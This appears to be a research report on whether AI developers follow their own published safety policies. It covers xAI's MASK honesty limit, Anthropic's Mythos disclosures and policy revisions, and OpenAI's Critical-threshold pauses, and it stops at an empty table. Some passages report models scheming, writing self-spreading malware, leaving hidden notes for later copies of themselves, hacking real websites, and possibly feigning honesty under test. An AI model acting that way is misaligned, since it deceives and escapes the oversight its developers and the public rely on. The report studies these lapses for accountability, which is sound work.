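Developers and evaluators already publish some of their terms. OpenAI has described the confidentiality and publication terms it uses with outside testers, and has agreed that Apollo can publicly explain the conditions of its work. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which covers several developers, states that the participants approved which non-public information METR could disclose. Readers therefore know that if a figure is missing, a company may have chosen to withhold it.

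A reader who wants to know how far a favourable report reaches needs answers to these questions:

- Which question did the evaluator answer, for which models and dates, and which related questions did it leave out?
- What did it ask to see, and what did the developer refuse or deliver late?
- How long did it have, and how many people did the work?
- Who chose the employees it spoke to, and was anyone from the company listening?
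- Could the developer veto the report, and what did the evaluator change after the developer's comments?
- How many redactions are there, of what kind, and does the evaluator think they were justified?
- Did the developer decline to confirm anything that employees said?

An evaluator could answer these questions about Tarn in a few sentences. It might write that two people tested Tarn-2's misuse filter for eight days, that they did not examine whether Tarn followed its policy, and that they asked for the minutes of the release meeting but did not receive them. It might also say that Tarn removed one passage about the filter's design and that the evaluator thought the removal was reasonable. Nobody could then credibly present the report as proof that Tarn had complied with its policy.

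Evaluators can disclose only the gaps they know about. METR and Redwood Research got the fuller set of transcripts because they noticed that some were missing, and a less careful team might have described its evidence as complete. A developer could reduce this problem by giving the evaluator a signed list of the relevant records, including those it won't share. The evaluator could then name the records it had not seen, and if an unlisted record surfaced later, the developer would have to explain the omission.

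## Recorded departures from written policies

Most known departures from safety policies came to light when a critic compared the developer's published documents or when the developer reported the departure itself. An admission is the best evidence that a departure happened, though the developer still chooses how to describe it. Two published documents that contradict each other are almost as good. A critic's reading of an unclear rule is weaker evidence, since the developer may reasonably read it differently.

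### xAI's limit on dishonest answers

In its Risk Management Framework of 20 August 2025, xAI (2025) set a deployment condition that anyone could check: a model must have "a dishonesty rate of less than 1 out of 2 on MASK".

MASK is a public test of whether a model contradicts its own beliefs under pressure. A reader quoted one of its questions in a comment on *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* (2025), a post by the watchdog AI Lab Watch. The model plays a marketing assistant at San Diego Zoo, and a tourist asks whether the zoo has living woolly mammoths. The tester also asks the same question neutrally and counts a lie if the two answers differ. The dishonesty rate is the share of questions on which the model has a consistent belief and explicitly contradicts it.

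In the *Grok Code Fast 1 Model Card* (2025), published six days after the limit, xAI reported a rate of 71.9% for a new coding model, which it released anyway. The card doesn't mention the limit. It says the result does not "currently pose serious concerns" because xAI had designed the model for coding and did not expect people to use it widely as a general assistant. xAI also considered the overall risk low because the model was weaker than its predecessor, Grok 4, on every test of dangerous knowledge and hacking ability.

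The limit has no exception for coding models or for weak ones. xAI's reasoning also conflicts with an earlier passage in the card, where the company wrote that it ran most of the Grok 4 tests on this model because people could use it for general chat. It then discounted the result of one of those tests, the honesty test, because it thought such use would be rare. Gallagher adds that the risk of losing control is arguably greater with a model that acts on computer systems than with one that only talks.

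xAI could have relied on a clause at the end of its framework. The clause allows that, for some types of release, the benefits "may outweigh the risks identified by a particular benchmark". xAI's example is giving a model with risky hacking abilities to trusted defenders. But Grok Code Fast 1 was on sale to businesses and through other companies' products, and the card contains no comparison of benefits and risks. If the clause covered any release that xAI thought worthwhile, the limit would never prevent one.

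The two documents show a departure, which xAI has not admitted, but they do not show who approved the release. xAI says in the framework that it designates "risk owners", but it names none in either document. The Information reported the violation about a month later, just after California's governor signed the law that would make developers follow their own policies. It quoted Zach Stein-Perlman, who runs AI Lab Watch, as saying that xAI was trying to break its policy "quietly". That is a little harsh, since xAI published the score in a table, but only readers who knew the framework would have seen that the score was too high.

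xAI's breach of its limit was clear but not necessarily dangerous. AI Lab Watch considers the limit nearly meaningless, because MASK mostly measures whether a model will lie when its instructions push it to. A model with hidden goals of its own could behave honestly in such a test to gain trust. The watchdog also thinks 50% is far too high, partly because refusals and evasions don't count as lies. Grok 2, an earlier model, lied on 63% of the questions and answered only 14% honestly.

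xAI had a second numerical limit, for a set of restricted questions about biology and chemistry. A model may answer fewer than one in 20. The card reports that Grok Code Fast 1 answered none of a broader set of harmful requests, but gives no result for the restricted set, so readers can't tell whether the model met this limit.

Later models scored just below the honesty limit when they reasoned before answering. Microsoft's catalogue page *Grok 4 Fast Reasoning* gives Grok 4 Fast a dishonesty rate of 47% with reasoning and 63% without. Grok 4.1 Thinking scored 49%, according to Gallagher. xAI may have trained the models to be more honest, or only to do better on this test. The framework doesn't specify which mode counts, so on a strict reading Grok 4 Fast exceeded the limit whenever a user turned reasoning off. By April 2026 xAI was using a modified version of MASK, according to its *Grok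 4.20 Model Card* (2026). Scores on that version may not be comparable with a limit set for the original.

### Partners' early access to Claude Mythos

The claim against Anthropic concerns a document that it published, allegedly too late. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.0, took effect on 24 February 2026. It requires a Risk Report every three to six months, and a shorter discussion of a new model in two situations between reports:

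- Anthropic publicly deploys a model that it determines is significantly more capable than any in the latest report.
- Anthropic determines that a model it uses internally could pose "significant risks above and beyond those posed by our public models". It then has 30 days to publish.

Anthropic made Claude Mythos Preview available to its own staff on the day the policy took effect, and later to a small group of outside partners. On 7 April it announced the model, named partners including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and said that many had already been using it "for several weeks". It published the discussion, its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), the same day.

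A post on the forum LessWrong, *Anthropic did not publish a “risk discussion” of Mythos when required*, argues that the partners' early access was already a public deployment. If so, Anthropic should have published the risk discussion weeks earlier than it did. The policy does not define "publicly deploy", and the post proposes counting any use outside Anthropic. It points out that the early partners run so much of the world's software that a misaligned model could do great damage through them.

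One commenter replied that a deployment is naturally called "public" only if ordinary people can use the model. Anthropic wrote in its *Claude Mythos Preview System Card* that it had decided not to make the model generally available, which supports this view. On this reading, Anthropic had no duty under the first rule, and its discussion of 7 April was voluntary.

However, Anthropic cited the first rule in the same system card to explain why it was publishing the discussion. It paraphrased the rule as applying "if we release a model", without the word "publicly". The commenter suggested that someone may have copied the passage from an earlier card or written it when Anthropic still planned a general release. That is plausible, but it would mean that Anthropic misdescribed its own obligation.

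Anthropic could argue that access for selected partners never counts as public deployment. This reading is coherent and would make the passage in the system card a drafting mistake. Anthropic could instead argue that public deployment began on 7 April, when it announced that more than 40 further organisations had access. It would then have to explain why giving those organisations access made the deployment public when giving it to the first partners had not. This second argument would fail if any of them had received access before 7 April, but Anthropic has not given the dates.

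The claim about internal use is weaker. The policy gives Anthropic 30 days to publish a discussion once it "determines" that a model poses significant extra risk, but sets no deadline for determining this. Anthropic published its discussion when Mythos had been in use for six weeks. It complied if it made the determination after about 8 March, or never made it. It described the risk from misalignment as "very low, but higher than for previous models", which could mean that it did or did not consider the extra risk significant.

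The same wording may explain why the Risk Report of February 2026 didn't cover Mythos. An internal model belongs in the report only once Anthropic has determined that it could pose significant extra risk, and on the first day of use the company could say it did not yet know. This is a weakness in the rule, because a finding about a model's risks would be most useful before staff start using it.

Anthropic is not known to have answered the post, and it has not said who decided that early access required no publication. It revised the policy again in May 2026. Anthropic (2026) describes one change as refining its approach to updates about individual models between reports, without mentioning the dispute.

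The post calls most of this "nitpicking" and says the delay probably didn't matter for the largest risks. It raises the concern that a company which can't follow a simple checklist will do worse with harder judgements under more pressure, but one disputed deadline is weak evidence for that.

### OpenAI and the Critical threshold

OpenAI's commitment to halt development at the Critical level lasts only until the company has "specified" adequate safeguards and security standards. After that, a separate requirement to have safeguards in place during development determines whether work can continue. The halt clause doesn't require OpenAI to publish the standards.

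After the Hugging Face breach in July 2026, Tyler Johnston and at least one other expert thought OpenAI had reached this point. The breach involved two models, GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had just released and was treating as High in cybersecurity, and a stronger model it had not released. Nathan Calvin of Encode told Nolan that, on his reading of the framework, "it looks awfully like" the unreleased model met the Critical criteria. Peter Wildeford, head of policy at the AI Policy Network, said that if the attack didn't cross the threshold, OpenAI needed "to say much more" about how the threshold worked. OpenAI said that its review of the breach involved outside advisers and that the board's Safety and Security Committee was overseeing the review.

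The dates that followed are not in dispute:

| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| 7 August | Said it could not rule out that Astra was Critical, and paused work with the model that did not meet stricter security requirements |
| 18 August | Announced that it had paused some reinforcement learning for two weeks and was still holding back its largest planned run |
| 28 August | Restarted the largest run |
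| 1 September | Designated GPT-6 Astra as Critical in cybersecurity |
| 3 September | Began releasing Astra to selected customers |

Whether OpenAI complied with its policy depends first on when the duty to halt begins. Astra probably reached the Critical threshold some time before OpenAI's finding on 1 September. If the duty begins when a model reaches the threshold, OpenAI had to stop development at that earlier point unless it had already specified the standards. If the duty begins when OpenAI makes a finding, it had nothing to halt until 1 September, and a slower review would have postponed the duty further. The 30-day rule in the Mythos case has the same weakness.

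OpenAI's position on 7 August fell between these two readings. It had treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High because it could not rule High out. Applying the same principle to Astra would have required a full halt that day, since the halt clause makes no exception for development that is secure enough. OpenAI paused only the work that did not meet its new requirements.

The sequence also depends on whether OpenAI had specified the standards in time. In the framework, OpenAI only promises to specify them. But the stricter August requirements could be some or all of the missing standards, since the clause allows OpenAI to set them elsewhere. To show that it complied, OpenAI would need a dated document stating what adequate protection at Critical means, approved before any work covered by the halt went ahead. If the largest run counted as further development of a Critical model, that date is important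 because the run restarted four days before the designation.

OpenAI released Astra two days after it was designated Critical. The framework does not forbid releasing a Critical model with adequate safeguards. OpenAI reserved Astra's full hacking abilities for a small group of testers, and the public version refuses advanced hacking requests. These measures address misuse by customers, but they would not stop a model from attacking someone on its own during a test, as happened in July.

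Under the framework, OpenAI's leadership made these decisions with advice from the Safety Advisory Group. Outsiders would need to know the group's recommendation and the date of the standards to determine whether OpenAI complied. The published record is consistent with compliance if the clause is read leniently, but does not prove compliance if it is read strictly, so the departure remains an allegation.

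### Lapses that Anthropic reported

Anthropic has admitted more departures from its policy than any critic has proved. In October 2024, after the policy's first year, it reviewed its compliance and listed four instances in which it "fell short of meeting the full letter" of the requirements.

| Requirement | What happened | What Anthropic changed |
|---|---|---|
| Test models every three months | It finished a round of tests three days late | Extended the interval to six months |
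| Use the autonomy tasks named in the policy | It used different tasks without updating the policy | Clarified the policy |
| Draw out the model's full ability | Some tests lacked basic techniques, such as letting the model reason in writing or taking the best of several attempts | Began tracking such gaps |
| Show that a model would stay below the threshold with a sixfold increase in scale | Tests in one domain were not designed to show this | Noted in the policy that its methods could not give confident predictions |

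Anthropic judged that all four departures posed minimal risk. The late tests were the clearest breach but probably the least important, because the company used the three extra days to improve them. The missing techniques could have mattered much more, since weak elicitation can lead evaluators to wrongly conclude that a model lacks a dangerous capability. Anthropic was assessing its own tests when it judged this risk to be low.

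In three of the four instances, Anthropic changed the policy's text as part of its remedy. Some of the changes were reasonable, since rushed tests can be worse than late ones. But part of any drop in breaches after the revision would come from easier rules.

The Risk Report of August 2026 described a much larger lapse. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026), Anthropic first deployed models with bioweapon filters in May 2025, but until April 2026 the filters did not run on the platforms where outside contractors rated and tested its models. About 50,000 people had access to these platforms and generated about 133 million exchanges.

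The cause seems to have been a configuration error rather than a decision. A setting meant only for internal use turned off both the blocking and the logging. The conversations never reached the usual safety logs, so nobody relying on those logs could have noticed the problem. The contractors' employers, not Anthropic, had vetted them. Anthropic acknowledged that an attacker could probably have got a job with one of these firms.

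When Anthropic found the fault, it had its model Claude Sonnet 5 search everything the contractors and others had written on the platforms. The model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams, 378 came from exercises in which people deliberately try to misuse a model, and 62 came from neither. Staff read all 62 of these and 30 of the exercise transcripts. They found no clearly concerning misuse, though a handful of conversations could have had both harmless and harmful uses.

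This is reassuring, but it depends on how well Sonnet 5 recognises dangerous biology in a large and varied set of conversations. Staff read 92 transcripts out of millions. A skilled attacker would also have avoided saying anything obviously harmful.

Anthropic concluded that the fault was very unlikely to have increased real-world risk. Even so, it said in August that its February rating of the risk from its models, made without considering the contractors' platforms, should have been low rather than very low. It also wrote that the discovery made it more likely that "other, similar issues unknown to us" existed.

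In April 2026, after an outside tip, Anthropic confirmed a second failure on the same platforms. A few contractors had exploited a flaw to obtain an access key and used models beyond their assigned work, including Mythos Preview without the filters for about two weeks. Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning about it, but the contractors had already had access for several weeks.

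Anthropic has admitted the facts in both incidents, but that the missing filters also broke its written policy is an inference. The policy required protection against misuse once a model reached the relevant threshold, and in October 2024 Anthropic had said it might relax the filters for carefully vetted users. It would have to argue that the contractors were such users, but it has conceded that many of the firms could not have screened out even a low-level attacker, so the vetting did not provide the protection the filters were meant to provide.

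In *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), Zvi Mowshowitz lists other disclosures from the report, including a case of unmonitored AI agents with access to sensitive resources. He also notes that models under test had unintended internet access 141,006 times and hacked real websites three times. Anthropic discovered this only in a retrospective review prompted by the events at OpenAI. These are safety failures, but they depart from policy only if the policy required something that would have prevented them.

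Mowshowitz thinks better of Anthropic for publishing so much, provided that it hasn't left out the worst. There is some evidence about omissions, because Anthropic had an instance of its model Mythos 5 review the draft report with access to internal messages and documents. According to the output, the draft was largely faithful, but one section was "more reassuring than the full record supports" and Anthropic had removed an important incident entirely. Anthropic published the criticisms and called them fair. A developer's own model is a poor substitute for an outside reviewer, and the review took only 24 minutes. A trust that elects some of Anthropic's directors could have requested an external review but had not.

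### Advice against releasing Claude Opus 4

An evaluator's warning can also change what a developer does when no rule requires it. Anthropic's May 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4 reports that Apollo Research tested an early version of the model and advised against deploying it, internally or externally, because it schemed and deceived so often when deception would help it reach a goal. Some of its attempts were crude but serious. For example, it tried to write self-spreading malware and left hidden notes for later copies of itself.

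Anthropic did not release that version. It had seen similar behaviour in its own tests and traced much of it to a flaw in training that made early versions too willing to follow harmful instructions. It trained the model further, concluded that it had largely fixed the problem, and released a later version that month with stricter safeguards.

Anthropic's release did not depart from its policy. Apollo's advice concerned an earlier version than the one released, and the policy did not give Apollo a veto. Anthropic also published the advice, which it could have kept private. However, the public evidence that the later version was better came mainly from Anthropic's own tests. A second assessment by Apollo, of the released version, would have been more convincing.

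### The cases side by side

The table leaves out Claude Opus 4, where there was no departure to classify.

| Case | Rule then in force | What was done | Who decided | Developer's answer | Standing of the claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok Code Fast 1, 2025 | Dishonesty below 50% on MASK | Release at 71.9% | xAI, nobody named | Not a serious concern for a coding model | Shown by documents, not admitted |
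| Mythos, partners, 2026 | Publish a risk discussion on public deployment | Partners had access weeks earlier | Anthropic, nobody named | None known | Alleged, depends on "publicly deploy" |
| Mythos, internal use, 2026 | Publish within 30 days of finding significant extra risk | Publication after six weeks | Anthropic, nobody named | None known | Alleged, depends on the date of the finding |
| Astra, 2026 | Halt at Critical until standards exist | Partial pauses, then designation and release | OpenAI's leadership | In July, that a review was under way | Alleged, depends on unpublished records |
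| Anthropic's first year, 2023–24 | Testing schedule and methods | Late or incomplete tests in four instances | Anthropic, nobody named | Minimal risk, policy revised | Admitted |
| Contractors' platforms, 2025–26 | Misuse safeguards on stronger models | No biological filters for 11 months | Apparently nobody, a configuration fault | Very unlikely to have raised real-world risk | Lapse admitted, breach of policy inferred |

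Only the xAI case combines a clear rule with published proof that the developer broke it, but of all the cases, its rule had the least to do with serious danger. The lapse in the contractors' case was serious, but it is less certain that the developer broke a rule.

### Scoring promises, disclosure and conduct

Researchers have tried scoring developers, which is more systematic than collecting incidents. The scores can measure the quality of a company's promises, how much it discloses, or whether it keeps its promises, and a high score on one is little evidence of how the company does on the others.

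In December 2025, Stelling, Murray and colleagues at the non-profit SaferAI scored the safety policies of twelve companies against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in industries where failures can kill people. The criteria cover how a company identifies, analyses and reduces risks, and how it governs that process. The companies scored between 8% and 35%. A policy combining the best practices from all twelve would have scored 52%.

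The policies most often left out details that cause disputes about compliance. Companies generally did not state in numbers how much risk they would accept, or specify the capability at which they would pause development. A low score therefore means that a company has less to violate. The method assesses the text of a policy, so it cannot detect violations. For example, xAI's policy contained the same honesty limit the day before it released Grok Code Fast 1 and the day after.

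Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) looked for public evidence that 16 companies had acted on eight voluntary commitments they made to the White House in 2023 and 2024. The commitments included testing models before release and protecting the files that contain them. The researchers scored each company's disclosures against a rubric based on the commitments. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and the average was a little over half. On protecting model files, the average was 17%, and 11 companies scored zero.

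A zero here means only that the researchers found no public evidence of security. Companies have good reasons to keep some security measures secret, so scores on this commitment probably make their conduct look worse than it is. A company can also score too well if it publicly describes a programme that it runs badly. The study measures whether the public can see compliance, which is useful because a commitment that nobody can check gives little assurance.

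The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, combines all three kinds of evidence in its AI Safety Index. For the winter 2025 edition, it collected information on 35 indicators for eight companies, and a panel of outside experts graded the companies in six areas. Anthropic and OpenAI received a C+ and Google DeepMind a C. The other five, xAI, Meta, Z.ai, DeepSeek and Alibaba Cloud, received a D or D−.

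Some of the evidence comes from the companies. Future of Life Institute's *FLI Index 2025 Winter Anthropic* (2025) contains Anthropic's answers to a survey, including a question that requests the web address of the company's whistleblowing policy. Such questions help reviewers find documents they might have missed. They also give an advantage to companies that answer fully, and reviewers usually can't check answers about internal practice.

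The index gives the broadest picture of the three, but its grades are the hardest to interpret. A company could earn a C+ with a strong policy that it sometimes breaks or a weak policy that it always follows. Experts may also disagree about how much a good document should offset poor conduct. Readers cannot convert the grade into a probability that the company will follow its policy at the next release.

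Suppose Tarn publishes an excellent policy with 50 requirements, explains how it meets 40 of them, and actually meets 30. The first kind of assessment would rate Tarn highly, and the second would give it about 80%. Only someone with access to Tarn's records would discover that it meets 60% of the requirements. None of the three efforts had that access.

### Why known cases cannot give a rate

A count of known cases doesn't show how often developers depart from their policies, partly because a more open company has more known lapses. Suppose a company called Tarn departs from its policy ten times in a year and reports eight. A rival departs 40 times and reports none, but journalists discover two. Tarn then has four times as many known departures as its rival, even though the rival departed from its policy four times as often. Anthropic's long list of admissions may partly reflect its willingness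 to look for problems and publish them.

Precise rules also make breaches easier to prove. AI Lab Watch could identify xAI's breach because the company had published both a limit and a score. If the policy had promised only "acceptable honesty", critics of the same release could at most have argued about the wording.

Critics also don't choose cases at random. The Midas Project looks for changes to policies and violations of them, so its list leaves out decisions that complied. Its findings also depend on what is visible. Gallagher describes Google's February 2026 release of an updated Deep Think mode, which scored 84.6% on a public reasoning test where Gemini 3 Pro had scored 31.1%. Google's policy calls for new evaluations after a "material increase in performance". A spokesperson said that the mode ran on Gemini 3 Pro and that the existing evaluations applied, and added that Google had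 conducted further tests.

A week later Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own safety report. The Midas Project inferred that Deep Think had already been running on the new model. The inference may be right, but it started from an eye-catching score on a public test. A similar increase in an ability that nobody measures publicly would not have attracted attention.

Even with a complete list of breaches, calculating a breach rate would require the number of times developers could have broken a rule, which nobody outside the companies knows. It is also unclear how to count breaches. The missing filters on Anthropic's platforms could be one lapse, eleven monthly lapses, or 133 million unprotected exchanges. The four instances from its first year include a three-day delay, so a rate that weighted each of them the same as the missing filters would be misleading.

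An auditor could estimate how often a developer breaks its policies by drawing decisions at random from the developer's complete records and checking each against the policy then in force. If the auditor checked 60 decisions and found no breach, it could say with 95% confidence that the developer broke its policy in fewer than about 5% of such decisions. The sample could still miss a rare and very serious breach, so the auditor would also need to examine every major release. The result would hold only for rules clear enough for the auditor to recognise a breach, and only if no decisions were missing from the records.

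## When developers change the policy

A developer can avoid breaking a rule by changing it before it applies. If Tarn raised the score at which its policy requires a misuse filter from 70% to 80% in March, it could release Tarn-2 in April with a score of 73% and no filter, and still comply with the policy.

All twelve policies in METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* provide for updates, and rules for such a new technology will sometimes need correcting. Whether a change corrects the policy or evades it depends partly on timing. If Tarn changed the figure a year before it trained Tarn-2, it can't have been trying to rescue that model. Critics can object only to changes they know about, and some laws now require developers to give notice. If developers also state their reasons, outsiders can check them. For example, if Tarn says its test questions leaked into the training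 data, someone can ask for evidence and ask why Tarn didn't replace the questions instead.

In March 2025 Anthropic promised to update the public version of its policy "before any changes take effect". It later changed this rule, and version 3.0 of the policy allows it to publish a change on the day the change takes effect.

### Anthropic's promise to define the next safety level

Anthropic's 2023 policy used AI Safety Levels (ASLs), with stricter safeguards at each higher level. Anthropic defined ASL-2, which covered its models at the time, and ASL-3, the next level up. It left ASL-4 for later because nobody had built such systems, and compared this approach to "building the airplane while flying it". But it committed to defining the capabilities that called for ASL-4, and tests to give early warning of them, before it trained ASL-3 models.

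| Version and effective date | What it said about ASL-4 |
|---|---|
| 1.0, September 2023 | Anthropic will define the capabilities and warning tests before training ASL-3 models |
| 2.0, October 2024 | Anthropic is "currently working on defining" further thresholds that would require ASL-4 |
| 2.1, 31 March 2025 | Anthropic withdraws the promise, adds thresholds above ASL-3, and will review all its thresholds whenever it upgrades its safeguards |

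Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025, less than two months after it withdrew the promise. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* alleged that the company released the model without meeting its 2023 commitment. Anthropic replied that the 2023 policy was "outdated", and later added that its current policy defined capability thresholds for ASL-4. Obsolete answered that the policy still lacked the warning tests.

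The documents support part of each account. Version 2.1 contains a threshold for substantially helping a state's weapons programme. Anthropic expected this threshold to require ASL-4 safeguards but left their details to a future update. So Anthropic had kept the part of its promise about capabilities, but the published policy did not fulfil the part about tests. Neither part was in force by the release date.

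Whether Anthropic dropped the promise "quietly" depends on which document one reads. Anthropic wrote in the changelog at the end of version 2.1 that it had "decided not to maintain" the promise, because thresholds "do not naturally come grouped in discrete levels". Its public page of policy versions described the same revision as "minor updates" and listed the changes to its thresholds and the new commitment to review them, but did not mention the withdrawn promise. Obsolete later corrected its article to note that a marked-up document linked from that page discussed the change.

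The release date may also be the wrong date to check, because Anthropic had to keep the promise before it continued training a model that had triggered the ASL-3 tests. If Opus 4 passed that point before 31 March, the revision came too late. Anthropic's spokesperson pointed Obsolete to the October 2024 revision, but the March 2025 changelog reads as if the promise had lasted until that month. An auditor would need the training records to settle the matter.

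Anthropic made a smaller revision even closer to the release, on 14 May, about a week beforehand. It narrowed the ASL-3 security standard, which Opus 4 would be the first model to need. Under the old text, the only insiders the standard didn't have to protect against were "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". The new text excluded all sophisticated insiders and all those working for a state. Anthropic argued that few employees could steal a model, and that the weapons threat came mainly from large numbers of users getting round the filters. That is plausible, and Anthropic listed the change in its changelog. But it probably knew by then that Opus 4 might need the standard. Only Anthropic's security records could show whether it already met the older, stricter version.

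### OpenAI's April 2025 revision

OpenAI's first safety policy was its *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023). Under it, evaluators were to fine-tune a model, or train it further, on dangerous tasks and then test that version too. Testing the fine-tuned version gives a better idea of what a thief or a determined attacker could get from the model.

OpenAI presented its revision in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) as a sharper focus on the most important risks, with stronger requirements for reducing them. According to *OpenAI just gave itself wiggle room on safety if rivals release 'high-risk' models*, Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, found that the new text no longer required safety tests of fine-tuned models, and wrote that OpenAI had omitted this from its list of changes. Mowshowitz also compared the versions, and warned in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*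 that readers should not rely on the list because it was incomplete.

Fortune (2025) quotes Adler as "overall happy" that OpenAI had updated the framework, and reports that other experts praised its clearer risk categories. OpenAI could also argue that evaluators must still try to bring out a model's full ability, and that fine-tuning is one way to do so. But allowing fine-tuning is a weaker commitment than requiring it. OpenAI also left the removal off its list, so readers of the list had no explanation to assess.

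OpenAI was more open about another change. *OpenAI may ‘adjust’ its safeguards if rivals release ‘high-risk’ AI* (2025) reports that the company said it might "adjust" its requirements, after assessing the risks, if a competitor released a high-risk system without similar protections. This made its safeguards depend partly on what competitors did, though it did not immediately lower any of them.

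In a 2023 footnote to its policy, Anthropic wrote that other companies' dangerous models would not make it acceptable for its own to be dangerous, and gave avoiding a "race to the bottom" as the reason. By March 2025, the policy had a different footnote, which allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if a competitor had passed a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards, because Anthropic's own addition to the risk would then be small. Anthropic would have to acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to act.

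When one company invokes a clause like this, others may become more likely to invoke theirs. If one careless company releases a dangerous model, a second may lower its safeguards in response, and a third can then cite both to justify lowering its own.

### Anthropic's commitment to pause

Anthropic's original policy committed the company to pausing training or delaying releases whenever it could build models faster than it could make them safe. Anthropic's *Responsible Capability Scaling* called this "perhaps the most notable aspect" of the policy. In October 2024 Anthropic restated its "core commitment" not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards.

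Pausing was the normal rule, but even this commitment had exceptions. The 2023 text allowed loosening the restrictions in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state racing towards catastrophe, and the later footnote on competitors was broader.

Version 3.0, of February 2026, made it the exception. Anthropic separated what it would do alone from what it recommended for the whole industry, which it said it "cannot commit to following" unilaterally. It still promises to delay development in two situations, both involving a model that could compress two years of AI progress into one:

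- Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close. It will delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses its lead.
- Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument. It will delay until it matches their safety.

Anthropic has no commitment to delay if it is in a close race with at least one careless competitor. Commercial pressure would probably be strongest in that situation. In April 2026 Anthropic added a clarification that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks this is appropriate.

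The revision also changed what happens when Anthropic is unsure. Under the earlier policy, if Anthropic couldn't show that a model was far enough below a threshold, it had to "act as though the model has surpassed" that threshold. Under version 3.0, the strictest duties begin when Anthropic determines that a model has crossed the threshold. But one new, stricter rule requires the board and the trust that elects some directors to approve the risk report if a decision to go ahead depends heavily on the argument that competitors' models are already dangerous.

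Anthropic announced the revision and explained it at length. In *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, Williams and Freund called it the policy's most significant update yet. Anthropic said it was restructuring the policy "before we reach these higher levels".

That claim is hard to check, because version 3.0 took effect on the day Anthropic gave its staff access to Claude Mythos Preview. The old text would have required Anthropic either to show that Mythos was well below the thresholds for helping state weapons programmes and for dramatically accelerating AI research, or to have security strong enough to stop theft by states. Anthropic later found that Mythos had not reached a research threshold much like the old one, which supports its account. But that finding depended on an executive's judgement, and the old duty to treat serious doubt as a positive result no longer applied.

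### The case for revising

Developers wrote their first thresholds when they knew little about the models those thresholds would apply to. Anthropic says its preset levels proved "far more ambiguous" than it had expected. Its models now pass most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it can't argue that the risk is low, but passing them doesn't prove that the risk is high. Laboratory trials take so long that stronger models are available before the results are in.

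This is a good reason to rewrite a threshold, but it doesn't fit the ASL-4 promise well. Anthropic left the level undefined in 2023 because it didn't know enough to define it, and the promise was meant to give the company time to learn. Anthropic's actual reason in 2025, that dangerous capabilities don't arrive in distinct levels, is better. It justifies reviewing each threshold separately, but not omitting warning tests.

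The main defence of version 3.0 is that one company's pause may not make the world safer. Anthropic argues that if careful developers stop, the least careful ones will set the pace, and the careful ones will lose their ability to do safety research. Suppose Tarn's models carry a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe and a careless rival's carry 3%. Pausing removes Tarn's 1%, so it raises the total risk only if the rival's risk rises above 4%. That could happen if the rival had been copying Tarn's safety research. The rival's risk could also fall if it had been neglecting safety to keep up with Tarn. Anthropic's argument depends on the first effect being larger, but Anthropic doesn't estimate either.

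The same argument can support OpenAI's clause on competitors. It gives little support to the other revisions, because writing warning tests or testing a fine-tuned model takes staff and time but is unlikely to let a careless rival take the lead.

Another defence is that developers are more likely to follow achievable rules. Anthropic cites a report by RAND, a research organisation, which describes security against the most capable states as "currently not possible". Anthropic could have kept its pause commitment by defining the higher levels to be easy to meet, but it said this would undermine the spirit of the policy. Openly dropping the commitment was more honest than making it meaningless. It may also lead to more candid verdicts, if Karnofsky is right about the pressure the old rule created.

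However, Anthropic's own experience is evidence for demanding rules. It says pressure from the old policy led it to build better filters against weapons questions, and that it met the ASL-3 standard at reasonable cost. In version 3.0, it tries to keep that pressure through published goals, which it calls non-binding. By April 2026 it had met two of its goals for safety work. This is encouraging but doesn't show what Anthropic would do if a goal conflicted with an important release.

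### The objection

According to Gallagher, Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht predicted in 2024 that companies would easily discard such policies "once they become inconvenient". If they were right, the policies offer the public little protection when it most needs it.

A company that considers only its own interests keeps a promise when doing so costs less than rewriting it. The cost of rewriting includes bad publicity and the loss of staff who believed in the promise. If rewriting a promise would cost Tarn $200 million, it will buy a $50 million filter to keep the promise, but it will rewrite it rather than accept a pause that costs $3 billion.

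Anthropic's record fits this pattern fairly well. It met the ASL-3 standard when the burden was reasonable, and gave up the pause commitment when it expected the higher levels to be much harder to meet. Its chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, said the company couldn't make unilateral commitments while competitors were "blazing ahead". Firstpost reports that the company also cited "heightened competition" and weak regulation. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, says more bluntly that requirements changed "when inconvenient". But Anthropic's motives need not have been selfish, since a company that sincerely believed pausing alone would increase the danger would have made the same change.

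A developer's promise can be valuable even if the developer can revise it. Anthropic's old policy lasted more than two years and produced real safeguards. That record gives much less reassurance about a future model that is both very dangerous and very profitable.

OpenAI's unlisted change shows a different problem. Testing fine-tuned models is a much smaller burden than a pause, but if nobody notices that a company has dropped the requirement, *R* is close to zero and even a promise that is easy to keep may not last. Disclosing every change raises *R*. A developer could raise it further by promising that any weakening of its policy will take effect only after six months, or only for models it has not begun to train. It could still correct mistakes in the policy, but the changes would come too late to help a model whose results it already knew. Real emergencies would need an exception, preferably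 one that someone other than the chief executive must approve.

### A version test for auditors

By July 2026 Anthropic had published nine versions of its policy, five of them that year. An auditor can't judge a decision against "the policy" without first working out which one applied. For each decision, the auditor should answer these questions:

1. Which version was in force on the decision date? Training, internal use and release may each fall under a different one.
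2. Who approved the change, and what did they know? The auditor should check whether they had seen results for a model that the change would affect, and whether the published list of changes mentioned it.
3. Did a release depend on the change? The auditor should apply the old version to the same evidence. If the outcome is the same, the change made no difference to that release.

The table applies the test to the cases above. Anthropic's rules require its board to approve changes in consultation with the trust.

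| Change | Version in force | Approval | Did a decision depend on it? |
|---|---|---|---|
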